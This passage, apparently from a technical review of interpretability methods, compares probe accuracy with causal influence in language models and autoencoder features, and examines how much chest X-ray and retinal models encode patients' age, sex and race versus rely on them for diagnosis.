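| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Accuracy is above 0.5 everywhere. Causality is mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, but it is much lower for research topics and for some categories in Qwen3 14B. In control tests, shuffling the parents of the test items reduced average accuracy to below 0.02, and random directions of the same length had a causality below 0.02 in every model.

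Sakata and colleagues compare the low causality scores with the known difference between what a model encodes and what it uses, but the scores are poor evidence that the models don't use information about the parent. They kept only items for which the model had chosen the right parent in a multiple-choice test. Unless the model guessed, that information must have reached its answer. A low score means that the estimated directions don't control the information well.

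Causality also varies a lot with the intervention, even for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, average causality over the five domains was 0.35 instead of 0.56 when the directions came from an ordinary linear classifier. The choice of layers mattered even more.

| Layers changed | Causality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

Someone who intervened only in layers 12–21 might conclude that the model doesn't use the parent category. That conclusion may be correct for that token in those layers, since the information might already have moved to another position, as Sakata and colleagues suggest, but it would be wrong for the model as a whole. The directions also came from layer 12, so they may fit the later layers badly.

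Prompt wording has a similar effect. The main experiments gave the model a list of options, while a second version asked it to complete a phrase such as "Cairo is part of". The scores below use each model's own test items instead of the shared set in the first table.

| Model and domain | Accuracy, list of options | Accuracy, phrase | Causality, list of options | Causality, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
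| Llama 3.1 8B, research topics | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, people | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B, research topics | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B, organisms | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but causality rises by 0.22 to 0.28. Perhaps a list of options gives the model other ways to reach its original answer. In a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, 86% of failed interventions left the model's top answer unchanged, as one would expect if the intervention was too weak.

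The difference between accuracy and causality doesn't measure how much information goes unused, because 0.8 on one scale isn't necessarily equivalent to 0.8 on the other. Accuracy requires the right parent to score highest among all the candidates, while causality requires one chosen rival to overtake the original parent, which starts ahead.

An intervention along a single direction can also produce a null result by missing information that the model uses in another form. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a result in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images. Probes did better in some layers than others, but changing the activation along one direction had no effect. In another model, Chameleon-7B, a probe on all 4,096 numbers in an activation was at its ceiling in every layer, while the intervention had its largest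 effect in layer 5. The Chameleon result is stronger evidence of a mismatch because the weaker effects in other layers can be compared with an intervention that works.

### Input and output scores

The studies discussed so far start with a concept and look for its direction. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find the directions first and then try to work out what each one represents. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it most strongly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that these words are a poor guide to what the feature does to the output.

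For each feature, they first list the 20 words that its direction would favour most if the model converted the direction straight into a prediction. They then compute two scores from this list:

input score = share of the feature's top activating words that are on the list

output score = *P*(with the feature amplified) − *P*(without), where *P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

Here *r* is the rank of the highest-ranked listed word, *p* is that word's probability and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. The researchers measure the output score on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". If amplifying a feature raises one of its words from almost no probability to the top rank with probability 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

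In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0.

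The output score is useful for choosing features. On a benchmark that rates how well a method steers a model's text towards a concept, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are improvements by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2 over the unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but for this benchmark they are comparing their results with lower ratings from an earlier study.

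These scores differ from encoding and influence as defined here, so the small overlap between them doesn't directly show that encoding and influence can occur separately. A feature for "hair" could respond to the words that usually come before "hair". It would then encode something about the text but have an input score of 0. The output score can similarly miss influence, because it counts only words on the feature's own list. When the researchers strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". The feature clearly influenced the output, even though its output score was near zero.

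The truthfulness experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct compared features with a named concept more directly. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features twice, by how closely they aligned with the truthfulness probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Some of this mismatch came from the first ranking, which ignored how active each feature is. A feature that aligns closely with the probe but is almost never active contributes little to the probe's reading. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose the 16 features by their contribution to the reading, switching them off flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned features.

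### Can an undetectable concept influence a decision?

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, argue that a concept can't have affected a network's decision if the later layers can't detect it in an activation. If they are right, an auditor could show that a network doesn't use a concept by showing that its later layers can't detect it.

Their detector is a retrained copy of the head, the part of the network after the chosen layer, rather than an ordinary probe. They adapt the copy's last step to give a yes-or-no answer, then retrain the copy, starting from the head's weights, to recognise the concept from the whole activation. They argue that if the head uses a concept, its structure must be able to extract the concept, so a copy should be able to learn to do the same.

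They are right to reject a linear probe for this purpose. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, each with the correct word written on it. At the third layer, the retrained copy revealed that the caption "cat" was associated with not being classified as a dog. A linear classifier did not detect this relationship. The head described earlier, which multiplies two numbers, is a simpler counterexample.

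*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that information can be present without being linearly decodable. A low probe score also applies only to the part of the network that the probe received. The counting transformer is therefore not a counterexample to Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's claim. In the middle layers, probes decode the count poorly from one shape token but well from CLS. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's detector would have received every token, and it should have succeeded because the network's remaining layers count without error.

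With some added conditions, we can prove a version of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's claim. Suppose we change only the concept in each of a set of images, and the average output changes. Then the output must exceed some threshold more often with the concept than without it, or the averages would be equal. For example, if the outputs are 0.2 and 0.4 without the concept and 0.4 and 0.6 with it, a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly. The original head plus a threshold therefore detects the concept better than chance, and it has the structure they require.

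The proof needs images in which only the concept changes. Suppose a layer computes the size of the nuclei minus how crowded they are, and the two are always equal in the dataset. The activation is then always 0, so no detector could recover size from it. Yet larger nuclei with the same crowding would change the activation, and perhaps the diagnosis. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, addresses part of this problem with a test it calls strong decodability: whether a probe still works, without retraining, after someone changes the inputs that determine the concept.

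The proof also covers only average effects. Suppose the concept *c* and another property *n* are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and a layer outputs only the number *c* × *n*. Whether *c* is +1 or −1, this number is +1 for half of the inputs, so no detector can recover *c* from it. But flipping the sign of *c* flips the number's sign for every input, which can change the head's output. The average output stays the same because the increases and decreases cancel. A probe could have read *c* perfectly in the previous layer, where *c* and *n* were still separate.

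Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili partly allow for this. They point out that later layers may merge a concept with others, and they start from the last layer and work backwards until the detector succeeds. In their example, existing classifiers for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" at the last hidden layer of a scene-classification network all responded to fields of dirt, which suggested to them that the network had merged the three into "animal". A sheep could still affect the classification by making the picture look more like one containing an animal. Whether "sheep" counts as undetectable therefore depends on whether a sheep is compared with a cow or with an empty field.

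The table sets out when a failure to detect a concept rules out its influence.

| What failed to detect the concept | Does this rule out influence? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe on one token | No. The concept may be in another token or need a nonlinear reader. |
| A linear probe on the whole layer | No. The head may use the concept in a nonlinear form. |
| A retrained copy of the head | Not by itself. There may have been too few examples, or the retraining may have failed. |
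| Every possible reader of the whole layer, on inputs where only the concept changes | Yes for an average effect, but not for effects that cancel out. |

In practice, an analyst can't try every possible detector. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili require the detector to reach an acceptable accuracy, but a concept with a small effect on the output might be detectable only slightly better than chance. With a few hundred examples, an analyst can't distinguish 52% accuracy from guessing. Their method can therefore make influence seem unlikely but can't rule it out.

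They also suggest that the detector's accuracy is a good guide to a concept's importance, but this doesn't follow from their argument. Detectability could be necessary for influence without being sufficient. In Darade and Thorat's networks, probes read the quotients almost perfectly from a position where the quotients had no effect on the answer.

An auditor who can edit the input doesn't need a detector. In the multiplication example, the causal concept effect would average to zero, but the changes for individual inputs would show the influence of *c*.

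## What do separate measurements show in medical imaging?

Medical imaging models often encode patients' age, sex and race very well, but how strongly a model encodes a characteristic is a poor guide to how much that encoding improves diagnosis. The improvement depends more on how closely the characteristic correlates with the disease in the data. Even a tiny gain in accuracy can come with large differences in error rates between groups of patients, which explains some of the apparent conflict between studies.

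### Race and sex in chest X-ray models

Deep networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, something radiologists can't do. Researchers then predicted race from the activations of networks trained only to detect disease, and warned that these networks might be using race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked how to show that a network does this.

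The test behind the warning is a linear probe. It freezes the disease network and trains a new last layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues ran it on a network trained on all patients in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and on three networks with less opportunity to learn about race. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the others.

| How the network was trained | White | Asian | Black |
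|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| To detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| On everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not at all (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race just as well from a network that had not been trained on X-rays, so its success with the disease network doesn't show that learning to detect disease taught that network anything about race.

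Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the probed information. "Necessary" is fair here because the disease network's last layer is linear, like the probe. If no linear probe can tell two groups apart, their average activations are equal, and so are their average raw outputs. In other cases, a probe can miss information that a network uses.

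They then tried three other approaches. In one, they trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for disease was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the original network, which might mean that race and sex don't help predict disease, or that the original network was already using them. In another, they plotted activations along their directions of greatest variation. In the jointly trained network, sex varied mainly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. This suggests that the disease layer could ignore race and sex, but such plots can miss weak effects.

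The third approach was to resample the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Among patients with abnormal X-rays, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients before resampling, and for 20% of both groups afterwards. After resampling, the network still detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in fewer of the affected Black patients (72%) than affected White patients (78%).

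Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, although statistical tests linked race to its output for effusion. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews later work with similar findings. Networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as well as one trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. But these studies all compare groups or networks, rather than changing the information about race and observing the effect on the diagnosis.

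### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed how strongly a network encodes age. They added a second head that predicts age to a network that detects effusion. During training, the age head's errors also adjust the layers that the two heads share. Multiplying these adjustments by a positive number makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative number makes them encode it less. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each.

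They used a new linear probe to measure how strongly each network encodes age. They measured unfairness as how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. If unfairness rises with encoding, they infer that the network uses age as a shortcut. The table shows the results for three versions of the training data. The signs of the published correlations are reversed here, so a positive number means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

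| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to none | −0.12 (not significant) |

Networks that encoded age about equally well could differ widely in fairness, so measuring only the encoding would not have revealed the difference. Among networks whose probes predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

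The same method found a shortcut involving race. Among networks that detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

The results were less clear for a network that diagnoses skin conditions. The network encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older patients, and people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. But changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on unfairness (a correlation of 0.18, *p* = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause, and suggest other possible causes, such as differences in how a condition looks in different groups. The evidence for this is rather thin, since 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

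The method can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. It also retrains the whole network for every setting, so it tests a training procedure rather than a network that a hospital already has.

### Removing 24 characteristics from chest X-ray models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed 24 patient characteristics one at a time to compare them on the same scale. (This is a different group from the one that introduced TCAV.) They used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from one Boston hospital. The characteristics were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions. Testing each characteristic with ten X-ray findings and six frozen foundation models gave 1,440 combinations.

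For each characteristic, they fitted a regression that predicts every number in the activation from that characteristic, and subtracted the predictions from the activation. They then trained a new linear classifier for each finding on what was left. Their measure of use, which they call dependence, is the resulting drop in AUC.

| Characteristic | Encoding | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
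| Race (Black or White) | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 |
| Heart failure | AUC 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the best encoded of the yes-or-no characteristics and had almost no value for detecting the ten findings. Heart failure was harder to read from the activations but had the largest effect.

The association between characteristic and finding predicted the drop much better than encoding did. Kim and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the characteristic. The size of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence. Among the yes-or-no characteristics, adding encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The order of the 24 characteristics was nearly the same in all six models.

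This would be expected if dependence comes mostly from the data. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect in and around the lungs, so a classifier looking for those findings benefits from signs of heart failure. A large drop in AUC can therefore reflect a medically valid association. Kim and colleagues also stress that a drop doesn't show that the classifier relies on the characteristic itself, because removing it also removes correlated image features. The direction of the relationship held for nine of the ten findings, but its slope did not transfer well. For four findings, a slope fitted to the other nine predicted dependence worse than a constant guess.

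The method removed only linearly decodable information. Afterwards, a small neural network could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used this information. A nonlinear removal method, tested on five characteristics, left their order unchanged.

Kim and colleagues compared these drops with differences in AUC between racial groups. The AUC for a finding differed by an average of 0.069 between the highest and lowest groups, while removing race lowered AUC by only 0.0015. Removing race barely changed the gap between groups, from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six main models. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues conclude that encoding, dependence and performance gaps are three separate quantities.

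The gap of 0.069 probably overstates how unequal the groups are, because taking the highest and lowest of four values picks up random variation, especially when some groups are small. The groups' average AUCs lay between 0.752 and 0.767, a much narrower range.

Kim and colleagues also tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had found that the model encoded race and missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. The race gap in AUC was 0.059, but the race dependence was 0.0013, so neither the encoding nor the gap showed that the model's diagnoses relied on race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) draws the same distinction for tissue images.

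### Shortcut or overlap?

Removing age can reduce a classifier's accuracy for two reasons, as the earlier example of glaucoma and ageing showed. Sharma calls the cause a shortcut if the classifier was using age to predict the disease, and an overlap if removing age also removed signs of the disease.

To tell them apart, the study repeats the measurement on patients for whom age and sex no longer predict the disease. A shortcut then loses its value, while an overlap keeps it. The test has five steps:

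1. Train a linear disease classifier on a foundation model's frozen activations.
2. Find the direction from the average activation of patients under 60 to that of older patients, and a similar direction for sex. Remove both directions, train a new classifier and record the loss in AUC.
3. Give each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient and repeat step 2. This shows how much AUC falls when the removed directions have nothing to do with real age and sex.
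4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs, and subtract the average loss with shuffled patients from the loss with real ones. The remainder is the excess loss.
5. Repeat step 4 with 20 different random pairings and average the results.

The largest losses were in PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs in which the healthy people are younger than those with glaucoma. PAPILA had enough patients for only 79 pairs, so Sharma matched on age but not sex. RETFound and Dual-IFM are foundation models trained on retinal photographs, while DINOv2 was trained on everyday images.

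| Model | Encoding of age (R²) | AUC lost on all patients (95% interval) | Excess loss after matching on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 0.65 | 0.057 (0.023 to 0.097) | −0.017 |
| DINOv2 | 0.34 | 0.090 (0.049 to 0.133) | −0.003 |
| Dual-IFM | 0.48 | 0.032 (0.000 to 0.065) | −0.010 |

DINOv2 encodes about half as much of the variation in age as RETFound, but its classifier lost more AUC when age and sex were removed. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that stronger encoding leads to a larger loss. The order reversed on ODIR-5K, a larger dataset where age is only weakly linked to glaucoma. There, DINOv2 had the smallest loss of the three models (0.008, compared with 0.022 for RETFound).

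A negative excess means that removing real age and sex reduced performance less than removing shuffled age and sex. The next table shows the range across three models for each task, including two chest X-ray tasks.

| Task | AUC lost on all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
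| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

When Sharma matched on age alone, RETFound on ODIR-5K and all three enlarged-heart models still had a small but consistent excess loss. This loss came from sex, since it disappeared when Sharma matched on sex as well. An auditor who had matched only on age would have attributed it to an overlap between disease and ageing. In the final results, no excess loss exceeds 0.005, which Sharma takes as the smallest effect the test can detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the original losses.

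### How large an overlap could the test miss?

The limit of 0.005 comes from experiments with known answers. In some of them, Sharma invented disease labels that depended on patients' ages but involved no overlap. With DINOv2, the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six attempts, with excess losses of up to 0.005. Checks like this are worthwhile for any shortcut detector, since three of the 13 detection methods in *ShortKit-ML*, a package for medical images, raised a false alarm every time on data without a shortcut.

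The opposite error is more worrying for the main conclusion. Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting the activations of eyes with glaucoma half a standard deviation along the age direction. Removing age and sex then lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients, but the excess loss after matching was only 0.007, because the new classifier could recover much of the missing signal from correlated directions. When the shift was half as large, the excess loss was 0.004, which is below the limit.

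The test could therefore miss a considerable overlap in retinal photographs. It was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where the same two shifts gave excess losses of 0.024 and 0.010, so the finding of no overlap is more convincing there. The evidence is weakest for PAPILA, because RETFound's excess loss ranged from −0.041 to 0.006 depending on how the 79 pairs were drawn.

The studies also define "shortcut" differently. Sharma uses the word whenever a classifier benefits from the association between age and disease in the data. Some of that association is real, because glaucoma becomes more common with age. A classifier that uses it may be more accurate overall but give more false alarms to healthy older people. Brown and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a characteristic is a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

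What counts as a shortcut can easily shift between diseases. Sharma describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, because classifiers detected it very well among patients of similar ages. But removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.010 to 0.012 on all patients and by almost nothing after matching, the same pattern that counted as a shortcut for glaucoma.

### New classifiers and existing ones

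Sharma, like Kim and colleagues, trains a new classifier after removing information, so both studies measure how much that information helps a new classifier, not how much an existing one used it.

In a further experiment, Sharma trained RETFound's last layers on PAPILA. The AUC for glaucoma stayed about the same, at 0.827 to 0.837 compared with 0.826 before, but among healthy eyes the correlation between glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The erasure test didn't detect this change. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.040 to 0.041 after the training, compared with 0.057 before it, or 0.044 before it at the same layer.

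The scores might correlate with age because older healthy eyes look more like eyes with glaucoma. An ophthalmologist who didn't know the ages or scores compared the ten healthy eyes that the original model scored highest with the ten it scored lowest. The high-scoring eyes were 15 years older on average, but the two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios (a high ratio is a common sign of glaucoma). This favours the explanation that the model uses age as a shortcut, although 20 eyes is a very small sample.

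Researchers can test an existing classifier directly, without modifying it, by changing the patient's apparent age or sex in the image. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) does this by generating 16 versions of each chest X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The result is reliable only if the generator changes age and sex without adding or removing signs of disease.

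*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) intervenes inside a language model. When asked to describe typical patients, the model described too many sarcoidosis patients as Black and too many hepatitis B patients as Asian. The researchers patched activations to change the patients' race. Patching a single layer had less effect on race than on gender, and patching several layers together worked better. Information about race therefore seems to be more spread out across layers, so a test at one layer could underestimate its influence.

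### Why one large study links encoding to unfairness

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) seems to contradict much of this. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, varying the task, training method and settings. They then compared how well each network encoded a demographic characteristic with how much its error rate differed between groups. For most tasks, the error was a missed disease, but for "no finding" it was calling a sick patient healthy.

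Networks that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Networks that encoded the least demographic information also tended to have smaller gaps at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode this information without using it, but they conclude that these networks do use demographic shortcuts.

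The studies differ partly in what they trained. Kim and colleagues, like Sharma, used frozen foundation models, whose encoding of age was fixed before anyone trained a disease classifier. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to detect disease. If age helps with that task, training can strengthen the network's encoding of age, so the encoding partly reflects the network's use of age.

They also compared networks trained for the same task on the same data. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, encoding and unfairness rose together among networks trained on the biased data, but networks with equal encoding differed greatly in fairness if their training data differed. Encoding might therefore help rank similar networks but be useless for comparing different characteristics or datasets.

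The studies also measured different outcomes. A characteristic can have little effect on AUC but a large effect on error rates. In an invented example, sick patients' scores follow a bell curve centered on 1 and healthy patients' scores follow one centered on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scores above 0 count as disease. Older people make up 62% of the sick and 38% of the healthy, so a classifier can improve slightly by adding 0.5 to every older patient's score.

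| Result | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| AUC within each age group | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Sick patients missed, younger / older | 16% / 16% | 16% / 7% |
| Healthy patients flagged, younger / older | 16% / 16% | 16% / 31% |

Dependence on age is only 0.006 by the measure Kim and colleagues use, and there is no AUC gap between the age groups. But the model misses disease more than twice as often in younger patients as in older ones, and it gives about twice as many false alarms for healthy older patients as for healthy younger ones. AUC within a group depends only on the order of its members' scores, so adding the same amount to every score in the group doesn't change it.

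The erasure experiment by Askari and Golnari shows something similar in real data. Erasing age, sex and race with LEACE lowered AUC by only about 0.01 to 0.02. But before erasure, the classifiers called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.167 to 0.054 with the BiomedCLIP model and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. It did not reduce the privacy leak described earlier.

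The improvement for younger patients had side effects. With BiomedCLIP, sick patients aged 80 and over had been called healthy slightly less often than the largest group, but after erasure they were called healthy slightly more often. RAD-DINO may have improved less because its erasure was incomplete. A small neural network could still read more age information from its activations than from BiomedCLIP's. The results come from only three random seeds.

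But error gaps don't always come from the use of demographic information. Glocker and colleagues removed the gap for "no finding" by balancing the test patients' ages and disease rates, without changing the network. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 133 classifiers for X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, traces such differences to using one decision threshold for every group. If the groups' scores are distributed differently for any reason, a shared threshold will produce different error rates.

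The correlations that Yang and colleagues report can't rule out such causes, or a training setting that affects both encoding and fairness. Their somewhat stronger evidence is that penalising a network during training for encoding demographic information gave the smallest average gaps at new hospitals. But this method, like that of Brown and colleagues, changes the whole network, so it may also have removed other information that contributed to the gaps.

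## When may the two be combined, and how should they be reported?

Multiplying a measure of a concept by the output's dependence on that concept makes sense if the measure is the amount of the concept in a particular input. The product is then the concept's contribution to the output for that input. If the measure is the quality of a probe, as in Br, the product isn't part of any output, and reporting the two estimates separately is more informative.

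### Contributions and probe quality

The earlier two-number network computes a tumour score of 2 × size + 0 × stain. Suppose the average patch has size 3 and stain 2, for a score of 6. A patch with activation (5, 4) scores 10, and the table shows where the extra 4 points come from.

| | Size | Stain |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the average | 2 | 2 |
| Change in score per unit | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to this patch's score | 4 | 0 |

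The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores. If the probe for size has an R² of 0.6, R² times sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for every patch, even one with average-sized nuclei, where size contributes nothing to the score.

Probe quality affects how precisely we know a contribution, because the analyst usually has to estimate the amount of a concept from the activation. If that estimate is typically off by 0.5, the contribution of 4 is off by about 2 × 0.5 = 1. If it is off by 3, the contribution is off by 6, and even its sign is in doubt. A poor probe therefore makes a contribution uncertain, but multiplying by R² makes it look small, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a weak effect.

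Doumanoglou and colleagues use their pairs of directions to compute contributions of this kind. For one concept at one position in an image, the formula is

contribution = (class weights · writing direction) × (reading at that position − baseline reading)

The class weights belong to the network's last layer, and the baseline is an artificial activation from the region where the network's predictions are most uncertain. If the first factor is 0.5, a position with a reading 3 above the baseline contributes 1.5, and one with a reading 1 below it contributes −0.5, before averaging over positions. The full breakdown also includes a correction for imperfectly learned directions and a residual that the concepts don't explain. Analysts should report the residual, because a large one means the named concepts account for little of the decision.

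Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept occupy several dimensions. They split each activation into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers. The relevance of each part is its inner product with the class weights, and the relevances add up to the raw output, apart from a constant. They draw one map of how strongly each concept is present and another of its relevance. In the two-number network, the patch (3, 5) splits into (3, 0) for size and (0, 5) for stain. Stain is more strongly present, with a length of 5 against 3, but its relevance is 0, while the relevance of size is 6.

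Both methods rely on the rest of the network being linear. For the earlier head that outputs max(0, size − 3), a patch of size 2 has a sensitivity of 0. Multiplying amount by sensitivity then gives a contribution of 0 relative to a patch of size 6, although the outputs differ by 3. Contributions also depend on the baseline and describe one input at a time, so they can't replace a measurement of influence across many inputs.

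An effect can also be broken down into meaningful factors. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the probability of words for a concept to measure how strongly a language model expresses that concept. It then traces the effect of changing an activation to three factors. This breaks down the effect itself, whereas Br multiplies a measure of the effect by the quality of a probe.

### The case for a single ranking

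An analyst with many concepts needs a way to rank them. The chest X-ray study of 24 patient characteristics had 1,440 combinations of characteristic, finding and model, and few readers would work through a pair of estimates for each. The analyst also needs to guard against directions that don't represent the named concept, which is the best reason for including R² in Br.

Experiments on language models give some support for using both criteria to choose what to study. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction of their truthfulness probe from Gemma's activations, 18.1% of the model's answers changed. Switching off only the 16 features most aligned with the probe, out of 16,384, changed about 7%. Switching off 16 features that both aligned with the probe and had a strong effect on the answer, according to the answer's gradient, changed 12.1%. However, in the related comparison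 described earlier, features chosen by their contribution to the probe's reading changed even more answers, 17.6%. That criterion resembles a measure of contribution more than a measure of probe quality.

Tiwari and colleagues selected features using the two criteria, then switched those features off to measure the effect. An analyst can do the same with concepts, ranking them by measured influence and marking those whose directions failed a check. This gives readers a short list in which no concept scores low in importance just because its probe was bad.

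### Thresholds, plots and intervals

The simplest alternative to a product is a threshold, where the analyst drops every concept with an R² below, say, 0.3 and reports influence for the rest. The invented results below show how this can go wrong. Influence here is the change in tumour probability, in percentage points, after someone edits the images to raise the concept by one standard deviation.

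| Concept | R² | Influence (95% interval) | R² × influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei area | 0.60 | 6 (4 to 8) | 3.6 |
| Stain | 0.95 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0.19 |
| Crowding | 0.15 | 7 (4 to 10) | 1.05 |
| Euler number | 0.02 | 1 (−9 to 11) | 0.02 |

The threshold discards crowding, the most influential concept, while keeping stain, which has little influence. A low R² doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. In Huang and Chang's counting network, a threshold would also have discarded middle-layer tokens that changed the answer even though the count could be recovered from them only poorly with probes. Huang and Chang add that patching alone doesn't show whether such a token carries reliable information about the task or only passes on an intermediate signal.

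A threshold is reasonable when the influence test uses the fitted direction, but the analyst should list the concepts it excludes as untested, not as unused. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives failed probes more weight, arguing that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong evidence, though open to revision, that the information is absent. That requires a serious attempt with several kinds of probe, so one linear probe with an R² of 0.15 isn't enough.

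A plot with encoding on one axis and influence on the other keeps all four concepts. Stain appears at the lower right and crowding at the upper left, so both mismatches are easy to see. The plot needs error bars, because without them the Euler number would seem to have almost as little influence as stain, although its influence could be as large as 11 points. The diagonal has no special meaning, since the axes have different units.

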